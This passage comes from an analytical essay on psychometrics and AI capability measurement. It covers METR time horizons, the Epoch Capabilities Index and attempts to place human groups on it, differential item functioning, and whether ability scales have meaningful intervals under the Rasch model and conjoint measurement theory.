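These ratios suggest that skill affects the horizon less than the 28-to-1 figure implies. Using typical fast programmers instead of typical slow ones would halve every horizon, which is equivalent to about four months of AI progress at the recent pace, while a factor of 28 would be equivalent to 21 months. Given these ratios, skill alone is also unlikely to explain why METR's contractors were 14 to 18 times slower on the five-minute jobs. Most of that gap probably comes from context, although many of the people in Prechelt's data were computer science students with similar training, and working programmers may differ more.

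Prechelt also checked whether people differ more on longer tasks and found that they don't. If anything, the ratio got smaller. This gives the constant-factor model some support, but it doesn't show that the same people were fast every time, because the ratio would stay the same even if everyone had an equal chance of being the fastest on each new task.

### Fast work and correct work

Everyone worked until the solution was complete and correct in only a few of the experiments that Prechelt collected. In the others, some people saved time by accepting a worse result. Times differed least when people reviewed documents for mistakes, since a reviewer can stop at almost any moment. Better reviewers seem to have found more mistakes instead of finishing earlier.

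A person's time therefore depends partly on how careful they choose to be. Van der Linden describes this trade-off between speed and accuracy as a curve for each person. Working faster lowers their chance of being right, and they choose a point on the curve when they take a test. A more able person has a higher curve, so they can get more answers right at the same speed or work faster with the same number of errors. Test scores rank people by ability only if they all work at the same speed. The slower of the two students above got eight questions right and the faster one seven, but we can't tell from this who would have done better at the same pace.

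Comparing different people can't reveal this trade-off. *Generalized Latent Variable Models for Location, Scale, and Shape parameters* finds, in data from the 2018 PISA school tests, that more able students generally took longer. Other studies that van der Linden cites found that correct answers tended to come faster than wrong ones. We can't infer from either result what would happen if a given student slowed down. To find out, someone would have to make the same student work at different speeds.

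The better choice between a fast worker and a careful one depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a careful programmer takes an hour and succeeds 90% of the time, while a fast one takes half an hour and succeeds 60% of the time. If tests reveal every failure and a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, the fast programmer needs 50 minutes per success on average and the careful one 67. If nobody notices the failures until customers complain, the careful programmer is probably worth the extra 17 minutes.

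Van der Linden's solution is to model time and success together. Each person has a speed and an ability, and each task has a time intensity and a difficulty. A task's time intensity and difficulty can differ a great deal. For example, adding four numbers takes longer than adding two, but anyone who can do the shorter sum can almost certainly do the longer one. Under METR's formula, which measures difficulty by human time, the longer sum counts as harder.

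METR's target scores avoid part of the problem, but its baseliners can still work faster by accepting a higher risk of failure. A joint model of completion time and success would distinguish programmers who are fast because they take that risk from those who are both fast and reliable. It would need many attempts by the same people, because one time and one result per person aren't enough to tell the two apart.

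### Who is ahead after eight hours?

When a task has no natural end, the evaluator has to choose how long people get, and that choice can determine who scores higher. In 1937 Thurstone drew a person's chance of success as a surface, reproduced by van der Linden, that falls as tasks get harder and rises as people get more time. A test with a time limit shows only the slice of the surface at that limit.

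RE-Bench measures performance at eight hours, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score that people reached in about that time. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4% of its attempts, o4-mini in 27% and o3 in 40%. If about half of the people scored above the group's average, o3 was not far behind a typical baseliner in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had excellent results in 2026.

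All of these comparisons use human scores after eight hours. People would have scored lower after two hours, and a model could have matched them more easily. How much more easily depends on how quickly people and models each improve. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested did better on METR's tasks with larger budgets, but most stopped improving long before they had used up their budgets.

Suppose that an AI model reaches a 60% chance of success within the first hour and stays there, while a person's odds of success double whenever the time doubles, as in a model by the psychologist Roskam that van der Linden discusses. If the person has a 33% chance after one hour, they have 50% after two, 67% after four and 80% after eight. The AI is ahead for the first three hours, and then the person overtakes it. An evaluator with a two-hour limit and one with an eight-hour limit would correctly report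 opposite results.

Roskam's formula assumes that anyone can eventually solve anything, since the odds keep doubling. In Wang and Hanson's later alternative, the chance of success levels off at a value that depends on the person's ability and the task, so a person whose chance levels off below 60% never matches the model.

It would also be fair to give people and models equal money instead of equal time. Eight hours of an engineer's time cost about $1,150 at the rate Kwa and colleagues use, while more than 80% of the models' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost for the same task. With equal money, a model could often make ten attempts instead of one. The extra attempts only help if someone can tell which one is best. That is easy when a program computes the score, as in RE-Bench, but much harder in most research.

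### Choosing the reference group

An evaluator who wants to know how hard a task is for a capable newcomer should time outside contractors. An AI model also starts without knowing the code, which may be why contractor time predicted its success better in METR's experiment. Contractor time is also the right measure for a company that would otherwise hire outside help. But it doesn't represent an average employee's time. Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are more skilled than most software engineers, which shortens the task lengths, but have much less context, which lengthens them.

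The completion times of in-house experts serve a different purpose, estimating how much of their work a model could save. Maintainers in METR's experiment took an average of 3.5 minutes to review each AI solution. If a maintainer can do a job in 5 minutes and has to do it anyway whenever the model fails, trying the model first saves time only if its success rate is above 70%, even without counting the time needed to write instructions. For a contractor who needs 81 minutes, the same model would be useful at a far lower success rate. Claims that AI could automate research at AI companies depend on the in-house experts' times, because the people it would replace know both the field and their own code.

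To find out whether AI has overtaken human ability, an evaluator needs to compare it with the best people available. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, so a model could outperform the baseliners and still be behind those engineers. But the best people are hard to identify from their times, because the fastest time falls as more people take part, and some people are fastest only by luck. With the variation METR estimates, the fastest of four people typically needs about 40% of the normal time, and the fastest of 12 about 25%. Kwa and colleagues report that their results were largely unchanged when they used the fastest recorded time for each task, or the slowest. However, these fastest times came from METR's pool of contractors, who may all be slower than a specialist chosen in advance for being the best in the field.

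METR could learn more by timing contractors and in-house experts on the same jobs, from a few minutes to a few days long. If the ratio of their times stayed about the same, one number would convert any horizon from one group's time to the other's. If the ratio shrank on longer jobs, as METR's four issues suggest, the evaluator would have to report a separate trend for each group.

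## Can groups of people and AI models share one axis?

A single scale for AI models and all the human reference groups would be much easier to use than separate trends for contractors, maintainers and every other group. In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to build one from test scores instead of working times. It used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI had developed for AI models alone.

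### How the index compares models that took different tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its data comprised 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The gaps aren't random, because researchers seldom give hard tests to old models or easy ones to new models. A plain average would therefore penalise any model tested mostly on hard benchmarks.

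Ho and colleagues use the IRT formula instead, but treat a whole benchmark as one item. A model's capability replaces ability, its score replaces the chance of success, and a benchmark's slope is what IRT calls discrimination. They search for the values whose predictions come closest to the recorded scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or the computing power behind each model, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

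The index now covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, which gives each model a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. It also sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4 points, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The index therefore gives the same score to a model that has taken only WeirdML and got 59% as to one that has taken only ARC-AGI and got 72%.

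This only works if other models have taken both tests, or if a chain of shared tests connects them. Suppose one set of models had taken only maths tests and another set only vision tests. We could add 10 points to the capability of every model in the first set and to the difficulty of every maths test without changing any of the predictions, so we couldn't use the scores to compare the two sets. We could compare them if a few models had informative scores on both kinds of test, or if both sets had taken a few of the same tests.

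Scores near 0% or 100% do little to link results on a common scale, because very different capabilities produce almost the same score. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models have done well.

Linking also requires the tests to rank everyone in the same order. The formula lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope, but the more capable test-taker must have the higher expected score on every benchmark.

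For AI models this is roughly true. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. The exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the reverse. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is very capable in its field.

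That concession matters more for people, because most experts are specialists.

### Human groups as pseudo-models

The Policy Lab added groups of people to the database as if each group were another AI model. It sorted the human scores it had collected into four levels of expertise, with separate entries for committees. Before the main analysis it removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, because they were easy for people and hard for AI. The remaining ones, mostly technical and scientific, gave this scale:

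| Group | Capability | Benchmarks with a human score |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH, GeoBench |

These numbers are on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, where zero is the difficulty of an old common-sense benchmark. GPT-5, the strongest model in the database at the time, scored 2.81, above individual experts and just below a committee of them. The lab estimates that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. If the trend continues, they will reach the level of top performers around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

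One reader objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that it claimed only that models match or exceed these people's accuracy on closed-ended test questions, which is a much weaker claim.

Even that claim is less secure than the neat order of the groups suggests. Ho and colleagues drop any AI model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. By that rule the lab could have kept only the skilled generalists. Epoch AI's current rule would exclude them too, because their 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is too close to 100% and leaves them with at most three usable scores. The position of top performers depends on one mathematician and one GeoBench player. (Some of the individual scores are also doubtful, such as the committee's score on PRBench Finance, which measures how often experts agreed with one another and not how often they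 were right.)

The human groups also share only three benchmarks. Average humans and domain experts share MMLU, skilled generalists and domain experts share GPQA Diamond, and skilled generalists and top performers share MATH. The committee shares no benchmark with any other group, so its place above domain experts depends entirely on AI models that took FrontierMath or PRBench as well as the experts' tests. The lab is therefore comparing an individual expert with a committee by how much harder one set of questions is than another for AI models. This linking is legitimate if the difference in difficulty is the same for people, but the comparison provides no way to check that.

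The same person can also belong to more than one group. On GPQA Diamond, domain experts and skilled generalists differ mainly in whether a question is in their own field, so a physicist counts as a domain expert on a physics question and as a skilled generalist on a biology question. The one-unit gap between 1.54 and 2.54 therefore partly reflects whether people are working in their own field, not only how able they are.

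### Why average people came out above experts

When the lab put the eight benchmarks back, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. This implausible result arose partly because average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as visual puzzles and common-sense questions, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The order of difficulty of these tests also differs between people and AI models.

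Neither cause would be enough by itself to reverse the order. An invented example shows why. Suppose that there are two benchmarks, one of puzzles and one of science, both with a slope of 1. AI models find the puzzles harder, so their results put the puzzles at a difficulty of 3 and the science questions at 2. If everyone took both tests, the scores would be:

| Test-taker | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
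| Average person | 88% | 27% |
| Expert | 98% | 73% |
| AI model | 50% | 73% |

The expert beats the average person on both the puzzles and the science test. But if the average person takes only the puzzles and the expert takes only the science test, the formula gives the average person a capability of 5 and the expert a capability of 3. The average person gets a lot of credit for doing well on puzzles that are hard for AI models.

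Suppose instead that people, like the models, found puzzles one unit harder than science. The average person, who gets 27% on science, would get only 12% on the puzzles. The formula would give this person a capability of 1 from the puzzles alone and the expert a capability of 3 from science alone, which is the right order even though they took different tests. The method is designed to correct for missing scores, and they cause no systematic error as long as everyone finds the same tests hard.

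If we go back to the original scores but have everyone take both tests, the human groups are in the right order again. Fitting both scores together puts the average person at about 2.8 and the expert at about 4.4. The AI model, at 3, now ranks just above the average person. But adding two more puzzle benchmarks with the same results raises the average person to 3.8, well above the model, although nobody's ability has changed. Even when complete data puts the human groups in the right order, their position relative to AI still depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes.

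The lab tried something like this remedy. It kept all the benchmarks and added estimated scores for tests that some groups had not taken. Most expert groups moved back above average humans, who were still too high on the scale. The lab attributes the remaining error to the lack of average people's scores on hard benchmarks, which is plausible because such scores would pull the group down. However, the lab's estimates assumed that experts would do well on easy tasks, so the experiment shows that missing scores could explain the strange result but adds no new evidence about what people can do. As the example suggests, even real scores for all the missing tests would not settle where people stand relative to AI.

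### Differential item functioning

Psychometricians call this disagreement about difficulty differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of getting it right. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. In the example above, puzzles are one unit harder than science for AI models and three units easier for people, so the two groups differ by four units.

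DIF can be large even when all the test-takers are AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' results on the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions it tested from MGSM, a set of school maths problems, and 31.8% of those from MMLU showed significant DIF relative to English. Across both benchmarks, the shifts in the affected questions would change a test-taker's 50% chance of answering correctly by roughly 38 percentage points. Translating a maths problem doesn't change the maths, so it would be surprising if the shifts between people and AI models were much smaller.

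Finding DIF requires comparing test-takers of equal ability, but their abilities are estimated from the same items. Researchers usually choose some items as anchors and assume they work the same way for both groups, so the result depends on which items they choose. If science is the anchor in the example, the average person is at 1 and both the expert and the AI model are at 3. If puzzles are the anchor, the average person is at 5, the expert at 7 and the AI model still at 3. The model therefore equals an expert or falls well below an average person, depending on the anchor, and we can't determine from the scores whether the puzzles are unfairly easy for people or the science questions unfairly easy for AI.

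By removing the eight benchmarks, the Policy Lab in effect chose science and technology as the anchor, and it says its results apply only to tasks in those fields. But the benchmarks it removed weren't faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) studied 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF came from small topics that the tests were supposed to cover. Removing every such item would make the groups easier to compare, but the tests would cover less. Similarly, an average human's 0.55 excludes visual puzzles and common-sense questions, so it leaves out much of what average humans are good at.

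### Four axes instead of one

In late summer 2026 the lab put the excluded benchmarks back and gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability. The formula multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results and subtracts the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped curve, which now starts at the level of random guessing, then turns this number into a predicted score. Because the formula adds the weighted abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

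The data were sparse for such a flexible method. Only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks was filled, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first is a weak expectation, which the data can override, that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last. The second is a fixed order of the human groups, so that on every axis, for instance, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist, and a committee at least as good as one of its members.

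Four axes predicted the scores much better than one. The lab left scores out, predicted them and added up the log probabilities it had assigned to the true values. The total was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the added assumptions, since four axes without them scored only about 107 lower. This is good evidence that one axis is too few when the tests include both visual puzzles and advanced science.

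The lab imposed the order of the human groups, so they would have come out in that order whatever their scores were. Adding the human order alone also made almost no difference to the quality of the predictions, which suggests that the data provide little evidence for or against it. The assumption is reasonable for some skills, such as solving easy puzzles, where experts probably do at least as well as other people. But on an axis defined by operating software or finishing long computer tasks, a chemist may be worse than a computer science student. The study therefore can't show whether people of differing skill form a single order.

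The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most. Its main results for the best AI models were:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
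| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has tested the best models |

Much of the models' lead in science comes from memory. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, people with a PhD in the field scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The lab thinks such tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do research, because no chemist knows all of chemistry. On the last axis, humans appear to have an advantage, but the comparison is with models from 2024 and earlier, many of which already scored around 90%.

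The positions of the human groups are also unstable. These results come from six of the lab's ten runs. The other four fitted the scores equally well and agreed about the axes, but put the human groups on average 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 higher on fluid intelligence. In those four runs, the best models were still below average humans on fluid intelligence but were about to overtake every human group on agentic tasks. In the first six, they would not pass a committee of experts on agentic tasks until mid-2027. So even someone who accepts all the lab's assumptions can't tell from the present data whether AI has overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles. Only the science results were nearly the same in all ten runs.

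### One common factor for people and another for models

The best argument for a single axis is that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. A single number, the general factor or g, can therefore summarise much of the difference between people. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to these correlations, not to the number of abilities someone has.

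AI models have a general factor too. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, proposed that models' test scores would show the same positive correlations. According to *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), their later results supported this, although the tests were unvalidated substitutes for the standard human ones. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance in models' scores on ten current benchmarks. The benchmarks range from graduate-level science to operating a computer terminal, and all ten are closely related to the factor.

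Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, among children aged 4 to 14, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size would be strongly correlated because all three increase with age, even though they don't come from the same ability. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation would disappear.

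Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, and its main factor explained about half of the variance. A much smaller factor distinguished models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Claude. The analysis had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

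Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. There might be one underlying ability, so that improving a model at one thing improves it at everything. Or there might be many unrelated abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI takes the smaller factor as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on coding doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at maths.

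People and models can share a scale only if they have the same general factor, not just one each. Height and weight are correlated in both dogs and people, but a dog's weight is a poor guide to the height of a person who weighs the same. Similarly, we can predict that a person who does well on doctoral chemistry questions can follow a simple story about everyday objects, but we can't safely predict this for an AI model, because the models' general factor describes which abilities have gone together in models so far. The lab's single-axis results suggest that the two factors match poorly across different kinds of task, since the lab had to remove benchmarks to get experts above average people.

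*Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI, makes a related point about personality questionnaires. In its example, open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to one question. If language models' answers don't follow this pattern, the question may be a bad measure of open-mindedness in models, or models may not have a trait of that kind. Either way, we can't put a model's score on the human scale. Ability tests have less of this problem, because an answer to a maths problem is right or wrong whoever gives it. But inferring general ability from right answers depends on the same sort of pattern.

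### What happens when people and models answer the same questions

Within a single subject, questions that are hard for people tend to be hard for models too. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) gave college algebra questions to six language models and compared the results with those of human respondents. The order of difficulty for GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.87 with the human order, close to what a sample of 50 people would give. For GPT-4, a stronger model, the correlation was 0.78.

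*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews later work of this kind. Researchers do this work mainly because they hope to try out exam questions on models instead of students. The paper also notes that smaller models sometimes resemble people more closely than larger ones do. If this holds generally, how hard a question is for people could become a worse guide to how hard it is for AI as models improve. The evidence is still thin, however, and a strong model may make too few mistakes to show which questions are harder for it.

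Difficulty estimates from models often put questions in the same order as those from people but differ in their values. In one case in the same review, the typical error was 1.9 units, on questions whose difficulties ranged over only four units. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions, ten language models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for students. If every question is two units easier for models, a shared axis can still work, with the models placed two units above the students in ability. It fails only if the difference varies between questions, and an overall error of 1.9 units doesn't show how much of the difference varies.

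Algebra questions are also much more alike than the benchmarks in the ECI. Agreement can be high within algebra and still be very low between algebra and visual puzzles. These studies suggest that people and models could share an axis within a narrow subject, perhaps with a few questions removed, but a single axis for everything remains doubtful.

### The missing test

One study could answer most of these questions. People ranging from beginners to the best experts in several fields, along with AI models of different strengths, would all attempt the same items, from ones nearly everyone can do to ones most specialists fail. The experts would answer common-sense questions and questions from each other's fields, and the beginners would attempt the hard science questions.

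Researchers could then estimate each item's difficulty twice, once from the people's results and once from the models', and plot the two sets of estimates against each other. If the points lay close to a straight line, people and models could share an axis. If the science questions formed one line and the puzzles another, each kind of task would need its own scale. The people's results alone would show whether experts outperform beginners on everything or only in their own fields, a question on which the Policy Lab had to make an assumption. Results on individual questions are important because a benchmark's average can hide items that are hard for people and models for different reasons.

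Items of medium difficulty would matter most, because a beginner who gets every easy question right and guesses at every hard one provides almost no information about the relative difficulty of items within either set. The study would also need people of intermediate skill, such as second-year students, to connect the beginners with the experts.

If 60 people each answered 200 questions, averaging ten minutes per question, the study would take 2,000 hours, somewhat less than METR's baseliners spent on its tasks. Those hours would include no work that takes a day or more, so the result would apply only to short questions.

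## Are the distances on a capability scale real, or only the order?

If researchers ran such a study and found that people and AI models do share an axis, at least for science questions, they would know who is ahead of whom. They still might not know by how much, because a ten-point lead near the bottom of the scale may not be the same difference in capability as a ten-point lead near the top.

### The same success rates on two scales

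Ann, Ben and Cara each answer many easy, medium and hard questions. The last two columns give their abilities on two different scales.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 75% | 50% | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| Cara | 90% | 75% | 50% | 2 | 9 |

On the first scale, the questions have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, and the IRT formula with a discrimination of 1.1 gives every success rate in the table. On the second scale, the difficulties are 1, 3 and 9, and the chance of success is ability / (ability + difficulty). Cara's chance on a medium question, for example, is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. Each number on the second scale is 3 raised to the power of the corresponding number on the first. The second formula cancels out this stretching, so both scales give the same chance of success for any person on any question.

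Cara's lead over Ben equals Ben's lead over Ann on the first scale, but is three times as large on the second. More testing wouldn't help us choose between the scales, because both give the same success rates. Physicists have the same choice. Their formulas usually multiply quantities, but Luce and Narens (1983) point out that adding the quantities' logarithms would be equally satisfactory.

Even if we insist on using differences, as the IRT formula does, the distances can still depend on the curve that turns a difference into a chance of success. Suppose we had only the results on easy questions, where Ann, Ben and Cara scored 50%, 75% and 90%. The usual S-shaped curve would make Cara's lead over Ben equal to Ben's lead over Ann, while a straight line would make it only three fifths as large.

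In *General capability*, an August essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lewis (2026) argues that the curve sets the intervals of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and he compares the index to IQ. Designers of classical IQ tests rank people by total score and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

### Equal steps in the Rasch model

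In the table, Ben's odds of success are three times Ann's on every kind of question (on the easy ones, for instance, his are 3 to 1 and hers are 1 to 1), and Cara's are three times Ben's. These success rates fit the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. The model is the IRT formula with the same discrimination for every item, so one more unit of ability adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds on every item, however hard.

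The unit therefore doesn't depend on which questions we choose. We can compare Ann with Ben using only easy questions or only hard ones and get the same answer, apart from chance. Rasch called this "specific objectivity".

We can even add two people's abilities, much as we lay two rods end to end. *Fundamental Measurement*, an article on a website about Rasch's methods, proposes that two people work independently on the same question, repeating it until they are both right or both wrong. If Ben and Cara do this with an easy question, the odds that they end up both right are 3 × 9, or 27 to 1. On the first scale, one person with an ability of 3, the sum of theirs, would have the same odds. The procedure assumes that they approach the question afresh each time, which people can't really do.

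Most tests don't fit the Rasch model because their items differ in discrimination, and the benchmarks in the ECI differ a lot. With Epoch AI's reported slopes, a ten-point gain on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

Lewis considers building a version of the index from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. Its unit would then have a clear meaning, but only as a change in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right has 2.25 times the odds of someone who gets four right, but it would be strange to conclude that the first person is 2.25 times as good at maths.

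### A test that doesn't assume a curve

The equal distances in the table don't depend on the Rasch model's particular S-shaped curve. They require only that the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, and rises with it along the same curve for all questions. Ann does as well on easy questions as Ben does on medium ones, so the gap between their abilities must equal the gap in difficulty between easy and medium. Ben does as well on easy questions as Cara does on medium ones, so the gap between Ben and Cara must be the same size. The straight line that fitted the easy questions can't fit all nine success rates.

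In 1964, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out the theory of additive conjoint measurement. They proved that if two factors such as ability and difficulty jointly affect a result, the order of the results can be enough to put both factors on an interval scale with a common unit, provided that the order meets certain conditions. Until then, the standard objection to measuring the mind had been that nobody can combine two amounts of ability as one can press two lumps of clay together and weigh them. Their proof showed that measurement doesn't require combining amounts in this way.

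One condition is that if Ben does better than Ann on one item, he must do better on all of them. This guarantees an order but says nothing about distances. The condition called double cancellation is more demanding, and the following results violate it:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ben | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Cara | 90% | 75% | 45% |

Ann, Ben and Cara are in the same order on every kind of question. Ben does better on hard questions (35%) than Ann does on medium ones (30%), so the gap between Ann and Ben must be larger than the gap in difficulty between medium and hard. Cara does better on medium questions (75%) than Ben does on easy ones (70%), so the gap between Ben and Cara must be larger than the gap between easy and medium. Together, these mean that the gap between Ann and Cara must be larger than the gap between easy and hard. Cara should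 therefore do better on hard questions than Ann does on easy ones, but Cara gets 45% and Ann gets 60%.

No choice of abilities, difficulties and common curve can produce these results if success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Passing the double cancellation test is weaker evidence for such a scale than failing is against it, because some tables pass and still don't fit any such scale.

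### Released prisoners and Danish recruits

Perline, Wright and Wainer, in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979), tried to join the two approaches. They described the Rasch model as a form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance, and applied both methods to two datasets. The first covered 490 released prisoners. Nine facts about each person, such as whether they had finished school, served as items in a test of the ability to complete parole. The second came from an intelligence test of 1,094 Danish military recruits, which Rasch had used as an example of data that fit his model.

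They grouped people by total score and calculated the share of each group that passed each item. They then checked double cancellation on three groups and three items at a time, testing only the direction that a correct order doesn't guarantee. It failed in 690 of the 2,916 testable cases for the prisoners (24%) and in 625 of 5,586 for the recruits (11%). A study of loudness had found failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%, so even the recruits' data, Rasch's own example, failed far more often than the best data from the study of the senses.

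Some of these failures must be due to chance, since one group of recruits had only ten people. Perline and colleagues had no way to calculate how many failures chance would cause, so 11% is hard to interpret. The check is also partly circular, because grouping people by total score is justified only if the Rasch model holds.

They also estimated everyone's ability twice, once with the Rasch model and once with a program that searched for whatever curve fit the data best. The two sets of estimates were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.990 for the recruits and 0.997 for the prisoners. This suggests that choosing the S-shaped curve does little harm. But the agreement was just as close for the prisoners, whose data failed the conditions badly, so it isn't evidence that the distances are real.

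Supporters of the Rasch model go further, and *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* calls the model both necessary and sufficient for turning ordinal counts into linear measures. Kyngdon objected that measurement means assigning numbers to observed relations, which the Rasch model doesn't do. Perline and colleagues themselves note that the probabilities in the model can't be observed. In reply to Kyngdon, Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008) concede in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint scale, but maintain that it could in principle.

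The model can estimate distances only because people sometimes fail easy questions and solve hard ones. If everyone always solved the questions below their level and always failed those above it, the results would show only an order. The size of the model's unit therefore depends on how inconsistent people are.

AI models would make better subjects than people for this kind of test. Perline and colleagues had to group people because one person's repeated answers to the same question aren't independent. Researchers can restart an AI model before each attempt so that it has no memory of earlier ones. METR's six or eight attempts per task are too few to distinguish a 30% success rate from 35%, but a thousand attempts at each short question would be enough to check double cancellation directly.

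### Has anyone shown that ability is a quantity?

The psychologist Joel Michell, of the University of Sydney, argues in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000) that psychometricians accepted that some psychological attributes are quantities without seriously testing this, and then ignored the fact that they hadn't tested it. In his view, they avoided the question by adopting an anomalous definition of measurement. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he complains that they hardly recognise there is a hypothesis to test.

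*Thorndike's Credo* traces the assumption to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1918 statement that "all that exists, exists in some amount and can be measured". It calls the belief that all ordered attributes are quantitative "the psychometrician's fallacy". Minerals, for example, can be ordered by hardness because diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, but the scratches don't show whether the difference in hardness between diamond and quartz is larger than the difference between quartz and chalk.

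Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that the charge may apply to older methods based on total scores but is largely irrelevant to IRT. Conjoint measurement in its original form does not allow for error, but people make careless mistakes and lucky guesses. On their account, psychometricians introduced probabilities to account for such errors, not to avoid testing whether ability is quantitative. They also argue that nobody can test that assumption by itself. An IRT model combines it with others, such as that there is a single ability and that the response curve has a certain shape, and if the model fails, any of them could be wrong.

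In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell answers that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. He argues that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. Someone who accepts that people and items have a consistent order can use double cancellation to test whether there is more than order.

Michell is right that such a test exists, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that it is hard to use with noisy data, as the data from the Danish recruits showed. According to the textbook chapter *Measurement Theory*, the psychometrician Sijtsma warned in 2012 that taking Michell's demand seriously would bring psychological research to a halt.

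That is a reasonable defence of exams, because an exam board mostly needs to decide who passes or who gets a place, and ranking the candidates is enough for that. It is a much weaker defence of graphs of AI progress, which people use to judge whether progress has sped up.

### Keeping the order and giving up the distances

Mokken scaling does not make the assumption. It requires the chance of success on every item to rise with ability, but each item's curve can have its own shape. No difference scale can fit the second table above, but Mokken scaling can, because Cara beats Ben and Ben beats Ann on every kind of question. Without the assumption, though, the abilities are only ordinal.

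Lewis thinks AI researchers face an unpleasant choice between the two methods. The Rasch model requires them to select benchmarks that fit strict assumptions, and it gives them a proper unit, but one of question answering rather than capability. Mokken scaling lets them use all the data but gives them no unit. The ECI lies between the two. It allows benchmarks to differ in slope, but its intervals depend on every benchmark's curve having the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts that this is true across chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks.

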